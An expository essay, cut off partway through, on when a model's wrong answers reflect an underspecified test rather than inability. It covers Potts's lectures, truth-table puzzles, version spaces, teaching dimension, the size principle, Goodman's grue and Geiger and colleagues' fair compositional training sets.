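# Was the model wrong or was the test unclear? Fair evaluation when the intended generalisation is underspecified

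## How a test can leave its intended answer open

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written rules. Developers judge such models mostly by giving them new inputs and comparing their outputs with a list of correct ones. This tests whether a model generalises, that is, whether it has acquired a rule that carries over to new cases. A model may give wrong outputs because it lacks the ability being tested, which is what testers usually conclude. It may also give them because several rules fitted everything it had to go on, and it followed one that the tester did not have in mind.

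Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, began studying this problem around 2019. They call a test "fair" when a model's wrong answers can't be the result of the test being unclear.

### Two puzzles

In the recorded lecture *Behavioral Eval of NLU Models, Pt 2* (2023), Stanford linguist Christopher Potts introduces the problem by asking what number comes after 3, 5, 7. Someone who takes these for odd numbers answers 9, while someone who takes them for primes answers 11. Both answers are reasonable. If the questioner was thinking of primes, 9 counts as a mistake, even though the person may know the primes perfectly well. Potts calls it "absolutely unfair" to scold anyone for such a mistake.

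In *Analysis methods in NLP*, a set of slides for the same course, Potts instead asks what follows 3, 3, 5, 4. One answer is 4, because the terms count the letters in "one", "two", "three" and "four", and "five" has four letters. A solver who considers only arithmetical rules will not find this rule. The answer a solver gives therefore depends on the range of rules they consider as well as on the numbers.

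The lecture's other puzzle comes from logic. The truth of a formula depends only on whether two statements, p and q, are true. A learner sees that the formula is true when p and q are both true and when only q is true, and must fill in the other two rows of the truth table. Two familiar formulas fit what the learner has seen: "p or q", where "or" allows both, and "if p then q". Logicians treat the second as false only when p is true and q is false, as in the table in Gawron's *Logic trees & Truth Tables* (2021).

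| p | q | What the learner sees | "p or q" | "if p then q" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
| false | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | nothing | true | false |
| false | false | nothing | false | true |

The two formulas agree on both rows that the learner sees and disagree on both rows that the learner must fill in. If the tester meant "p or q" and the learner settles on "if p then q", the learner scores zero out of two. Tossing a coin for each row would score one on average. A learner with a complete command of logic can therefore do worse on this test than a coin. (Other formulas fit the two rows too, and the next section counts them.)

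### The terms

The learning target is the rule or behaviour the tester wants the model to have learned, and the model is scored against it. The evidence is everything the model could use to infer the target, including training examples, examples in a prompt, instructions and rewards. In the logic puzzle, the target is "p or q" and the evidence is two rows of a table.

The intended rule is underspecified when the evidence also fits at least one rival rule that gives different answers on the test. If the two rules differ only on cases outside the test, the choice between them cannot affect the score. A disambiguating example is one on which the intended rule and a rival give different answers. In the logic puzzle, either of the missing rows would be such an example, as would a fourth term in the sequence 3, 5, 7.

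A learner still has to give an answer when its target is underspecified. Its inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over others that fit the evidence equally well. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the standard example (MIT OCW lecture slides, 2004). A thing is "grue" if someone observes it before a certain time t and it is green, or if nobody observes it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined before t supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. People choose green, and the natural defence is that this hypothesis is simpler because it contains no arbitrary date. Goodman replied that simplicity depends on the vocabulary one starts from. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green". On that view, the preference comes from the learner rather than from the emeralds. In a neural network, the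 design, the training procedure and any earlier training all contribute to the bias.

A test is fair if its evidence determines the learning target, given a stated hypothesis class or a stated baseline learner. The hypothesis class is the set of rules that count as possible, and the evidence must rule out all of them except the target. A baseline learner is a simple reference program that must be able to learn the target from the evidence. Without either, some rival rule of the "grue" kind would fit the evidence but give different answers elsewhere, unless the evidence included the complete list of answers.

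### From a wrong answer to a conclusion about the model

In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) ask of any evaluation whether the model has received "data sufficient to support the kind of generalization we are asking of it". Unless we are sure that it has, they argue, we can't tell whether a failure comes from a limitation of the model or from a gap in the data "that no model could overcome".

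1. A wrong answer shows inability only if a learner with the ability would have answered correctly.
2. A learner with the ability can be relied on to answer correctly only if the evidence fixed the target.
3. Two rows of the table did not fix the target, since "p or q" and "if p then q" both fit them.
4. So a wrong answer that follows "if p then q" cannot be charged to the learner.

Suppose that only those two formulas are possible and that a capable learner picks between them at random. It fails the test half the time. A learner with no grasp of logic, which guesses both rows, gets at least one wrong three times in four. A failure is then only one and a half times as likely from the incapable learner as from the capable one, so it is very weak evidence that the learner is incapable. Now suppose the learner is also told that the formula is true when p is true and q is false, which eliminates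 "if p then q". The capable learner never fails on the remaining row, while the guesser still fails half the time, so a single failure shows that the learner is not the capable one. Real models make occasional slips, so one failure in a real test is not conclusive, but the extra row still makes it stronger evidence.

The argument does not show that the learner is capable, because a learner that fails the puzzle may also be very bad at logic, and the test cannot reveal this. The argument also does not excuse every wrong answer. Someone who continues 3, 5, 7 with 8 has followed neither the odd numbers nor the primes. If those are the only rules being considered, 8 counts against the solver even though the puzzle is ambiguous.

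Potts suspects that researchers have a motive to overlook this. In the Stanford lecture, he says that proving a whole type of model cannot learn some feature of language is a headline result, while finding a gap in the training data is much less interesting. He thinks the gap is the more likely explanation, though he offers this as a judgement and gives no count of cases. Potts (2020), in *Adversarial testing*, had already advised readers to keep in mind whether a system's failure is the fault of the model or of the dataset behind it. Answering that question after the event usually takes a further experiment, in which the tester supplies the missing examples and tests again.

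### What "fair" does not mean

"Fairness" can be misunderstood here in two ways. One is to think that it means fairness to the model. Potts says in the lecture that nobody is particularly worried about the mistreatment of models. He is concerned that a tester may blame a model for a fault in the specification. The other is to take the word in its more common AI sense, the equal treatment of groups of people. Potts (2021) appears to use it that way himself in *Causal abstractions of neural networks*, in a list with bias, reliability and robustness. Whether a model treats groups of people equally is a separate question from whether its test was fair.

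A fair test can also be extremely hard. Geiger and colleagues built artificial datasets that provably met their standard for fairness, and no model they tried solved the task perfectly.

People often succeed at tests that are unfair in this sense. Potts describes an experiment called relational match-to-sample, in which the experimenter shows two red squares and then offers a choice between a pair of identical shapes and a pair of different ones. Very young children choose the identical pair, or the different pair if the experimenter starts with two different shapes. Some animals, including crows, can also do this. The children can't tell from the set-up that sameness is the property to match, yet they need essentially no training. Potts still considers the task unfair and the success a puzzle about human and animal cognition.

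The standard still applies even if a model ought to manage what a child manages, because it only restricts what a tester may conclude from a failure. A model that fails where children succeed has a different inductive bias from theirs, which matters to anyone who wants machines to guess as people do. But the failure doesn't show that the model is unable to represent sameness, since it might only have lacked a few disambiguating examples.

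### A perfect score does not identify the rule either

Potts also describes a program that takes a number written out in English and answers "even" or "odd". It is right about "four", "twenty one", "thirty two", "thirty six" and "sixty three". Potts then shows in his slides that the program consists of a table with exactly those five entries and an instruction to answer "odd" to everything else, so it answers "odd" to "twenty two". It is right about 53 of the numbers from one to ninety-nine, namely the fifty odd numbers and the three even numbers in its table.

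He then describes a better program, which passes all of those trials and also gets "twenty two", "five", "eighty nine" and "fifty six" right. It splits its input at the spaces and looks up the last word in a table that runs from "one" to "nine". If the word is not in the table, it answers "odd". This is a reasonable theory of English number words, but it gives the wrong answer for "ten", "twelve", "fourteen", "sixteen", "eighteen" and the round tens from "twenty" to "ninety". Those are its only thirteen errors between one and ninety-nine. A tester who drew ten different numbers at random from that range would miss all thirteen about 23% of the time, and would record a perfect score for a program that classifies twenty as odd.

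Potts ends with a program that also handles "sixteen" correctly, but he does not show how it works. In a follow-up lecture, Stanford's *Analysis Methods for NLU, Part 1* (2023), he concludes that passing more trials can never guarantee that a program will give the right answer for every number. By the same reasoning, he says, a test may reveal that a model has a harmful social bias, but a clean result cannot certify that it has none. Huang (2025), in *Model Analysis and Interpretability*, states the limit a little differently, saying that such tests offer no insight into behaviour beyond the distribution tested, meaning the range of inputs from which the test cases come. Huang's version is easier to defend, because a large random sample of numbers below a hundred would give a good estimate of how often the last-word program errs in that range, even though it would prove nothing about numbers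 in the thousands.

The same thing happens in research. In *Evaluating NLU Models with Harder Generalization Tasks*, Geiger (2019) built a set of artificial sentence pairs to test logical reasoning. For each pair, the model had to decide whether one sentence entailed the other, contradicted it or did neither. Geiger first divided the pairs at random into training and test sets, but then realised that every combination of quantifiers, modifiers and negation appeared in the training set, so a model could succeed by memorising the combinations without reasoning. He replaced the random division with a much more restrictive one, after checking that a simple hand-designed program could still solve the task perfectly. The standard neural models did very badly on it.

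Huang (2026), in *Behavioral Analysis and Input Attribution*, distinguishes performance, which is getting a test's items right, from competence, which is being able to do the task. One example uses the same kind of sentence pair. Given a sentence stating that an actor paid a judge, a model correctly accepts that the actor paid the judge, but it also accepts that the judge paid the actor. The model behaves as if any sentence made of the same words must follow, and on the original pair that rule gives the same answer as understanding the sentence would. A model may also answer an exam question correctly through memorisation, because the question and its answer were in the training data.

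In the logic puzzle the learner has to infer the tester's rule from a few rows of a table, while in the even-odd case the tester has to infer the program's rule from a few answers. Either inference can go wrong when two rules agree on every case seen so far, and telling the rules apart requires a case on which they disagree. Potts found such a case, "sixteen", by reading the program. A tester who had listed "looks only at the last word" as a possible rule could have chosen "sixteen" without reading the program.

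## Listing the rules that the evidence still allows

A tester can look for rival rules before any model takes the test. The check has three steps.

1. Declare a hypothesis class that includes the intended rule.
2. Strike out every rule that conflicts with the evidence.
3. Compare the answers that the surviving rules give on each test item.

An item on which all the survivors agree is fair, and any other item is not.

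In computer science, a version space is the set of rules that fit all the evidence so far. *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) describes a method that finds every rule consistent with a set of positive and negative examples. The method processes the examples one at a time and removes the rules that conflict with each, so it never has to revisit earlier steps. The paper discusses it in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules for chemical spectroscopy.

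Suppose that every rule in the class has the form "accept all whole numbers from k upwards", with k somewhere between 1 and 100. The learner sees that the rule rejects 40 and accepts 47. Seven rules fit this evidence, with k from 41 to 47. All seven reject everything up to 40 and accept everything from 47 on, so test items in those ranges are fair. The rules differ on the six numbers from 41 to 46, so the tester can drop those items or supply more examples. The tester only has to store the most generous rule, which starts at 41, and the strictest, which starts at 47, because every rule between them also fits the evidence. Mitchell's method saves space in the same way.

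### The truth table worked out

A formula in p and q is either true or false on each of the four rows of its truth table, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible formulas if we count those with the same table as one. In the logic puzzle, the learner sees two rows, both marked "true". Each of the other two rows could be true or false, so 2 × 2 = 4 formulas fit the evidence.

| Surviving formula | p true, q false | p false, q false |
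|---|---|---|
| "p or q" | true | false |
| "if p then q" | false | true |
| "q" | false | false |
| "always true" | true | true |

The evidence allows four rules: "p or q" and "if p then q", which Potts names in the Stanford lecture, plus "q", which ignores p, and "always true", which ignores both. On each missing row of the truth table, two of these rules give "true" and two give "false", so neither row is a fair test item. If the target is "p or q", that rule gets both missing rows right, "if p then q" gets both wrong, and the other two get one right each. A learner that picks one of the four rules at random therefore averages one right out of two, the same as flipping a coin for each row.

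The row where p is true and q is false, with the answer "true", was enough to decide between Potts's two formulas when no others were possible. With all sixteen allowed, adding this row rules out "if p then q" and "q" but leaves "always true", which still disagrees with "p or q" on the last row. Only the last row can rule out "always true", and once it is included, no unseen row remains for the test. Every other target has the same problem, because changing its value on a single unseen row always produces another of the sixteen formulas. The evidence therefore has to include all four rows to leave only one formula.

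A smaller class changes the result. Suppose the tester and the learner both know that the formula is one of four familiar ones.

| Formula | Both true | Only q true | Only p true | Neither true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "p and q" | true | false | false | false |
| "p or q" | true | true | true | false |
| "if p then q" | true | true | false | true |
| "p if and only if q" | true | false | false | true |

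All four formulas are true when p and q are both true, so using that row as one of the puzzle's two examples rules none of them out. The other example, where only q is true, leaves "p or q" and "if p then q". If the tester had replaced the first example with the row where neither is true, only "p or q" would have remained. The learner would still have seen two examples, and the other two rows would have made a fair test.

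### How many examples a rule needs

In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) studied how few examples a helpful teacher needs to identify a rule. They define a teaching sequence for a rule as a series of examples that fits that rule and no other rule in the class. The order of the examples does not matter, so a teaching sequence is also commonly called a teaching set. The teaching dimension of a class is the size of the smallest teaching set for the rule that needs the most examples.

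Among the four familiar formulas, "p or q" needs only one example, because it is the only one that is true when p is true and q is false. The other three need two each, so the teaching dimension is two. For the class of all sixteen formulas, it is four. If the evidence contains a teaching set for the target, every possible test item is fair relative to that class. Evidence that falls short of a teaching set may still be enough for a particular test, as long as the formulas that fit the evidence agree on every item in the test.

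Goldman and Kearns prove that finding the smallest teaching set is equivalent to minimum set cover, a standard problem for which no fast exact method is known. Take "p and q", which has three rivals. The row where neither statement is true removes "if p then q" and "p if and only if q". The row where only q is true removes "p or q" and "if p then q", and the row where only p is true removes "p or q". Removing all three rivals therefore takes two rows, the one where neither statement is true and either row where only one is true. A tester doesn't need the smallest set, though, and can check whether a set of evidence is sufficient in one pass through the list of rules.

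The four familiar formulas each give a different pair of answers on the two rows where p is false, so the labels on those rows identify which of the four the tester has in mind. Goldman and Kearns, in earlier work with Robert Schapire, called such a series of inputs a universal identification sequence. It suits a tester who wants to run the same experiment with many targets, since only the labels have to change.

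The benefit of restricting the class of rules is clearer with more inputs. Suppose each item has ten yes-or-no features, and every rule in the class requires particular values for some features and ignores the rest, as "red and round" does. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning*, which credits Goldman and Kearns with the result, gives the teaching dimension as min(r + 2, n + 1), where n is the number of features and r is the number that matter to the rule. For "red and round", that is four examples. The teacher first shows two accepted items that are both red and round but differ in all eight other features, which proves that none of the eight matters. The teacher then shows two rejected items, one that lacks only redness and one that lacks only roundness, which proves that both features matter. If the class were unrestricted, the learner would need to see all 1,024 combinations of features.

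Random examples narrow down the rule less efficiently than chosen ones. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) compares the two for threshold rules such as "accept everything from k upwards". If a learner receives n random examples, its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. If the learner can choose which cases to ask about, it can halve the uncertain range each time, so its error shrinks in proportion to 1/2ⁿ. A teacher who knows the rule needs only two examples, one just either side of the boundary. A large random training set may therefore leave a small gap in the range the tester wants to test, which two well-placed examples would have closed.

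### One rule that needs nearly everything

Identifying the correct rule can take many examples even when the class of possible rules is small. For example, the task might be to classify the number words from "one" to "ninety nine" as even or odd, with a class that contains the correct rule and ninety-nine others, each wrong about a different number. Each example rules out only one of the others, so identifying the correct rule takes examples of all ninety-nine numbers. Any of the other rules can be identified from a single example that pairs the number it gets wrong with the label it assigns.

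Goldman and Kearns use a class with this structure as a worst case. A class's teaching dimension is at most the number of its rules minus one, since one example is always enough to remove one rival, and this class reaches that limit. They also prove that whenever a class reaches the limit, removing one particular rule reduces its teaching dimension to one. Here that rule is the correct one, so the tester cannot remove it.

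How much the rival rules matter depends on the test. Each of the ninety-nine agrees with the correct rule on ninety-eight numbers, so a model that learned one would lose at most one mark on a test of the whole range. Goldman and Kearns mention a possible variation of their model in which the examples need only remove rules that are not "close" to the target, and by that standard a tester could tolerate all ninety-nine. A tester who asks only about the one number missing from the training data cannot tolerate them, because the whole result then depends on a case the evidence left open.

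### Lists too long to write by hand

Two inputs allow 16 formulas, which fit on a page, but three allow 256 and four allow 65,536, so a program has to make the list. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on problems with many correct answers. For each problem, a program lists every hypothesis that fits the observations. The list must be sound, meaning that everything on it fits, and complete, meaning that nothing that fits is missing.

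One group of problems closely resembles the logic puzzle. Two yes-or-no inputs stand for traits of a mother and a father, and the model must propose expressions in "and", "or" and "not" that reproduce the observed outcomes. Chen and colleagues treat two expressions as the same only if simple rearrangements turn one into the other, so "p or q" and "not (not p and not q)" count as two hypotheses even though they have the same truth table. This makes sense for a study of how many explanations a model can produce, but in a fairness check they count as one because they give the same answer on every test item.

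In another group, each hypothesis is a causal diagram whose arrows connect causes to their direct effects, and each observation records what changes when someone disturbs one part of the system. A disturbance spreads along the arrows to everything downstream. Suppose one diagram has arrows from A to B and from B to C, and a rival diagram adds an arrow from A to C. In both diagrams, disturbing A changes B and C, disturbing B changes C, and disturbing C changes nothing else, so both remain possible after every observation of this kind. It would be fair to ask a learner what happens when someone disturbs A, but unfair to ask whether the direct arrow from A to C exists. To make the second question fair, the tester would have to provide a different kind of evidence, for instance by disturbing A while holding B fixed.

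Chen and colleagues usually drew as many proposals from each model as there were hypotheses on the list. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, often kept producing valid hypotheses, but they found a smaller share of the list as it grew longer because they repeated earlier proposals. The same thing happened with real genetic data, where over a hundred hypotheses fitted the observations.

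The researchers explain this with a simple bound. If K hypotheses together take up a share α of a model's probability, then N independent attempts will produce on average at most K + N(1 − α) different hypotheses. For example, if five hypotheses take up 99% of the probability, a hundred attempts will produce at most six different ones on average. Newer models may spread their proposals more widely than those of 2025 did, but the bound applies to any system that concentrates its probability this heavily on a few hypotheses.

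A tester who asks a language model to suggest rival rules is therefore likely to get an incomplete list. If even one rival on the list fits the evidence but disagrees with the intended rule on a test item, the evidence doesn't settle the answer to that item. If none does, the item may still be unfair because of a rule that nobody thought of. Most tests in ordinary language have this problem, since no program can list every rule that a model might learn from English text.

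### How the examples were chosen

Striking out rules ignores how the examples were chosen, which is information a learner could use. The numbers 3, 5 and 7 fit both "odd numbers" and "primes", so neither rule can be struck out. But suppose the learner also knows that they were drawn at random, with replacement, from all the numbers up to 100 that satisfy the rule. There are 25 primes in that range and 50 odd numbers. If the rule is "primes", the chance of drawing 3, 5 and 7 in that order is (1/25)³, or 1 in 15,625. If the rule is "odd numbers", it is (1/50)³, or 1 in 125,000. The draws therefore favour "primes" by 8 to 1.

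The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum named this effect the size principle. As the course notes *The Number Game & the Size Principle* explain, a rule with |h| members gives any particular series of n random draws a probability of (1/|h|)ⁿ, so the advantage of a smaller rule grows exponentially with the number of draws. A large rule makes the data look like a coincidence. For example, if the rule were "odd numbers below 100", three random draws would all be prime only about one time in nine.

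A ratio of 8 to 1 still leaves both rules possible. A solver who started with no preference between them should now give primes a probability of 8/9, or 89%, while one who had thought odd numbers eight times as likely should now be undecided.

The result is different if someone is reciting a list in order from 3. Both "the odd numbers from 3" and "the primes from 3" make 3, 5, 7 certain, so the numbers are not evidence for one rule over the other. The same is true if the tester picks the three numbers without regard to the rule and then tells the learner that the rule accepts each of them, because both rules accept all three.

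How the examples were chosen is therefore part of the evidence, so two testers can show a learner the same three numbers and give it different amounts of information. The learner can use this evidence only if it has information about how the examples were chosen. A tester who draws primes at random and then presents them as the start of a sequence gives the learner no reason to prefer primes.

Even with random draws, "odd numbers" stays in the version space until an example contradicts it. Only 2, the one even prime, can do that, and each draw has a 1 in 25 chance of producing it. Until 2 appears, each draw doubles the odds in favour of primes, which reach 1,024 to 1 after ten draws. A tester could treat a rival rule as excluded once the odds against it pass some limit, such as 1,000 to 1. This standard is weaker than elimination, and it depends on the learner's knowledge of the sampling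 as well as on the examples.

Goldman and Kearns avoid relying on such knowledge because a teacher and a learner could then agree on a code in which the choice of examples identifies the rule, whatever the labels are. They instead require the examples to lead every learner to the target, as long as the learner's rule fits what it has seen.

Later work relaxed this requirement, partly because one awkward rule can raise the teaching dimension of a whole class. *A Note on Hardness of Computing Recursive Teaching Dimension* (2023) describes a version in which the teacher first handles the rules that need the fewest examples, removes them from the class, and repeats the process with the rest. In the number-word class, each of the ninety-nine faulty rules needs one example, so the teacher removes them all in the first round. Only the correct rule is left, and it needs no examples. A learner that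 knows this plan can reason that a teacher with a faulty rule in mind would have shown the fault. Without that knowledge, the learner still needs evidence covering all ninety-nine numbers.

### Why no amount of evidence is enough by itself

Goodman's riddle about green and "grue" emeralds shows that it is incomplete to say, as researchers often do, that a model did or didn't have "enough data" to learn something. His construction works on any test with an item that is not in the evidence. We keep the intended rule but change its answer on that item alone. The new rule fits all of the evidence and fails the test.

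For number sequences there is even a formula. The expression

2n + 1 + (k − 9)(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/6

gives 3, 5 and 7 when n is 1, 2 and 3, because the last part is then zero. When n is 4 it gives k, and k can be any number at all. With k = 8, the formula vindicates the solver who continued the sequence with 8. Showing the solver more terms would not exclude such formulas, since a longer expression of the same kind fits any finite number of terms and then continues however one likes.

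A few years after his work on version spaces, Mitchell pointed out that if every possible rule is allowed, exactly half of the surviving rules accept any given unseen case, however much evidence has come in. This is because each survivor that accepts the case has a twin that rejects it and is otherwise identical. The table of four surviving formulas shows this on both missing rows. A learner that treats all survivors alike has no basis for an answer, so any learner that generalises needs an inductive bias. Testers who allow every rule can therefore test fairly only on cases the learner has already seen.

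The size principle can favour a rule that does not generalise. The numbers 3, 5 and 7 fit the rule "just these three numbers", which beats "primes" by (25/3)³, or about 579 to 1, under random sampling. Like the even-odd program with five entries, this rule covers only the examples seen. A solver who prefers "primes" must have ruled out the three-number rule, or thought it very unlikely, before seeing any numbers.

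Goodman's answer to his own riddle was entrenchment. People have used "green" in many successful predictions and have hardly ever used "grue", so "green" is better entrenched and is the term to carry over to new cases. If this worked, testers could limit their class to the rules they can state in well-entrenched terms. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that the theory does not solve the riddle. Testers of machines have a separate reason for caution, because entrenchment reflects how people have used words, and a network trained only on rows of truth tables has no access to that history.

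### Fairness relative to a declared class

A class can also be too narrow. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) pointed out that a learning program with one fixed language for expressing concepts may be unable to describe a new concept, and so unable to learn it, if that language doesn't suit the task. They proposed programs that could extend their own language.

Testers can make the same mistake. Suppose the target is "q", but the tester has listed only the four familiar formulas. If the learner sees all four rows, every formula on the list conflicts with the evidence, so the tester can tell that something is missing. If the learner sees only the two rows where p is false, "p or q" alone survives, and the tester has no sign of a problem. A tester knows the target and can make sure it is on the list, but a missing rival is harder to notice. Suppose the tester instead intends "p or q" and shows those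 same two rows. No other formula on the list fits, so the tester will conclude that the test is fair. A learner that settles on "q" will then answer "false" where p is true and q is false, and the tester will blame the learner.

A critic may object that fairness is not a property of the test, because the verdict depends on the list. Every test would be fair, even with no evidence, if the tester listed only the target rule, and no test on unseen cases would be fair if a critic listed all possible rules. On this view, a tester who calls a test fair is only reporting which rules they were willing to consider.

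The results depend on the class, but less than the objection implies. Here are the results for the original two-row puzzle under four classes.

| Formulas allowed | Number in class | Survivors after two rows | Rows that the hardest formula needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "p or q" and "if p then q" only | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The four familiar formulas | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| All that depend on both p and q | 10 | 2 | 4 |
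| All | 16 | 4 | 4 |

The puzzle is unfair under all four classes of rules, because each class includes "if p then q" and the evidence still allows it. To defend the puzzle, someone would need a reason to exclude "if p then q" and any other remaining rule that conflicts with the target, and it is hard to see what that reason could be in a test of logic.

The verdict depends on the class once the learner also sees that the formula is true when only p is true. In the first three classes, "p or q" is then the only rule left, but in the class of all sixteen, "always true" also remains. Whether the test is fair now depends on whether the learner might have adopted "always true". It plainly might have, because all three examples it has seen have the answer "true", and a program that has learned to answer "true" to everything fits them perfectly. A tester who left "always true" off the list made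 a mistake, and a critic can show this by naming that rule and the row where p and q are both false.

The main advantage of declaring the class of rules is that anyone can repeat the elimination, add a rule they think is missing, and see whether the result changes. A tester who only asserts that the model had enough data is also assuming that some rules don't count, but without saying which.

The declared class also limits what the tester can conclude from a failure. If the evidence removes every rival in the class and the model still gets the answers wrong, the model may be unable to learn the target, or it may have adopted a rule that fits the evidence but that the tester never listed. The tester can sometimes tell which from the wrong answers. If they all follow a simple rule such as "always true", the list was probably too short. A missing rule can't explain answers that conflict with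 the evidence itself, because any rule added to the list would have to fit that evidence.

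## Building a test that provably contains enough evidence

When there are too many rival rules to list, a tester can use a baseline learner instead, as Geiger and colleagues do. If a simple program can learn the target from the data, the data contains enough evidence for at least one learner.

The program must start with little built-in information, because a program that already contained the answers would make every test look fair. The one that Geiger and colleagues use starts with only the information about which parts of an input combine with which, and otherwise just stores what it has been shown.

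### Composition trees

Many tasks break down into smaller steps. To work out (2 + 3) × 4, we add 2 and 3 to get 5, then multiply 5 by 4. The multiplication gives the same result whether the 5 came from 2 + 3 or from 1 + 4.

A composition tree is a diagram of such a calculation. The inputs sit at the leaves, which are the ends of the branches. Every other point in the tree, or node, has a function that takes the values directly below it and passes its result upwards. The value at the top is the answer. If a node a has the nodes c₁ to cₘ directly below it, then

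value(a) = fₐ(value(c₁), …, value(cₘ)),

where fₐ is the function at that node. Formally, a composition tree consists of the tree itself, a set of possible values for each node, and a function for each node above the leaves.

### A learner that memorises each step

The baseline learner starts with the shape of the tree and an empty table at each node above the leaves. Each training example gives it the inputs and the correct value at every node. At each node, the learner copies the values from below and the resulting value into the table. From the example (2 + 3) × 4 = 20, it records that the lower node turns 2 and 3 into 5, and that the upper node turns 5 and 4 into 20.

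To answer a new question, the learner looks up one table after another, from the leaves to the top. Suppose it has also seen (1 + 4) × 6 = 30. It can then work out (1 + 4) × 4, which it has never seen, because its lower table contains 1 + 4 and its upper table contains 5 × 4. It cannot work out (2 + 2) × 4, because its lower table has no entry for 2 + 2 and it does not guess missing entries.

Geiger and colleagues call a training set fair, with respect to a target function, if this learner learns the function perfectly from it. Fairness is guaranteed if, at every node, each combination of values that could reach the node occurs in at least one training example. Each node's function then receives every possible input during training, so its table has no gaps.

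A training set that contains every possible case is fair, but it leaves nothing new to test. The definition is useful because a single step usually has far fewer possible inputs than the whole task. Suppose the task is to add two digits and multiply the sum by a third, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. The addition table needs 100 entries, one for each pair of digits. The multiplication table needs 190, because the sum can take 19 values and the third digit 10. Each example fills one entry in each table, and 190 well-chosen examples can fill both tables. The other 810 cases can serve as a fair test.

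### Eight sentences of logic

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with eight sentences, such as "T implies not-F", where T stands for true and F for false. Each sentence consists of a letter, the word "implies", an operator and another letter, in that order. The operator is either "not", which reverses the truth value, or a dummy written ε, which leaves it unchanged. The lower node of the tree applies the operator to the right-hand letter, and the upper node applies "implies" to the left-hand letter and the result. As in the logic puzzle, "implies" gives false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. The learner has to learn what all three symbols do.

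The training set contains four of the eight sentences.

| Training sentence | What the operator does | What "implies" receives | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| T implies εF | ε turns F into F | T and F | F |
| T implies not-F | "not" turns F into T | T and T | T |
| F implies not-T | "not" turns T into F | F and F | T |
| F implies εT | ε turns T into T | F and T | T |

These four sentences meet the condition because "implies" receives all four combinations of truth values and each operator receives both T and F. The learner can therefore answer the other four sentences, which form the test. For "T implies not-T", it looks up "not" with T and finds F, which it learned from the third training sentence. It then looks up "implies" with T and F and finds F, which it learned from the first training sentence. In the same way, it finds that "T implies εT", "F implies not-F" and "F implies εF" are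 true.

A fair training set needs at least four sentences, because the learner has eight facts to learn, four about "implies" and two about each operator, and each sentence supplies two of them. There are 70 ways to choose four sentences out of eight, and only four of them give a fair training set, so a tester who split the sentences in half at random would get one less than 6% of the time.

The training set also contains a misleading pattern. The two letters differ in all four training sentences and match in all four test sentences. This doesn't affect the memorising learner, because its table for "implies" records only truth values, not letters. But it could easily mislead a model that pays attention to the letters. Models that rely on surface patterns can therefore do badly on a fair test.

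### What one missing sentence does

Suppose the tester replaces the training sentence "F implies not-T" with "F implies not-F" and moves the old sentence to the test. The training set still has four sentences, and both operators and both letters still appear in every place they can occur. But "not" now receives F both times and never T, while "implies" receives F and T twice and never F and F. Each of these two missing table entries could be true or false, which leaves four possible rules.

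| "not-T" | "F implies F" | T implies not-T | F implies not-T | F implies εF | T implies εT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | T | F | T | T | T |
| F | F | F | F | F | T |
| T | T | T | T | T | T |
| T | F | T | T | F | T |

The first two columns show how each rule fills the missing entries, and the other four show its answers on the test. The first row is the intended rule. The rules agree only on "T implies εT", so the evidence leaves three of the four test items undetermined. In the second row, "implies" repeats its right-hand side. In the third, "not" makes everything true.

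The four rules score four, two, three and two out of four when marked against the intended rule. A learner that picked one of them at random would average 2.75. A tester who hadn't noticed the gap might conclude that such a learner had partly mastered logic, when it had learned everything it could from the training data.

The weaker condition in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) would not have revealed the problem. It requires only that the parts of every test case appear somewhere in training, in any combination, and the altered training set satisfies it. The paper treats this condition as necessary for a test of recombining known parts, and the three undetermined items show that it isn't sufficient to make such a test fair.

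### Why the intermediate values matter

The original four training sentences passed the check because the learner saw the truth value of the right-hand side as well as the final answer. If it saw only the final answers, it could adopt the rule "false if the sentence starts with T and contains ε, otherwise true", which ignores the last letter. This rule gets all four training sentences right, but it gets both "T implies not-T" and "T implies εT" wrong on the test. The intermediate values would have excluded it, because they show that εF is false and εT is true, while a rule that ignores the last letter must treat the two alike.

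Even if the learner knows the shape of the tree and knows that the hidden value in the middle can take only two values, six different sets of answers to the test still fit the four final answers. No test item has the same answer in all six, so the whole test is undetermined. Geiger and colleagues therefore say that any model they compare with the baseline should receive the value at every node during training.

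In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) studied hidden intermediate values on a larger scale. In one task, each input was three symbols from a set of 50. A randomly generated function turned the first two symbols into a hidden value, and another turned that value and the third symbol into the answer. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, on the final answers alone. They then tested the models on new inputs whose individual steps had all occurred in training. A learner that only memorised steps would have answered all of these correctly if it had been shown the hidden values.

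Without the hidden values, a learner has to work out which pairs of symbols are interchangeable. It can do this by noticing that two pairs give the same answer when combined with the same third symbol. In principle, 5,000 training examples were enough, because they provided at least one such match wherever a test item needed it. But even with 10,000 examples, the models were much slower to learn items backed by few matches than those backed by many. They needed less data when the training examples spelled out the intermediate values.

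### A fair test in English

Geiger and colleagues then applied their method to natural language inference, in which a model must label a pair of sentences "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral" (neither). Their English dataset later became known as Multiply Quantified Natural Language Inference (MQNLI). One pair is "every tall kid happily kicks every rock" and "no tall kid does not kick some large rock". The first sentence entails the second because a kid who kicks every rock kicks the large ones too.

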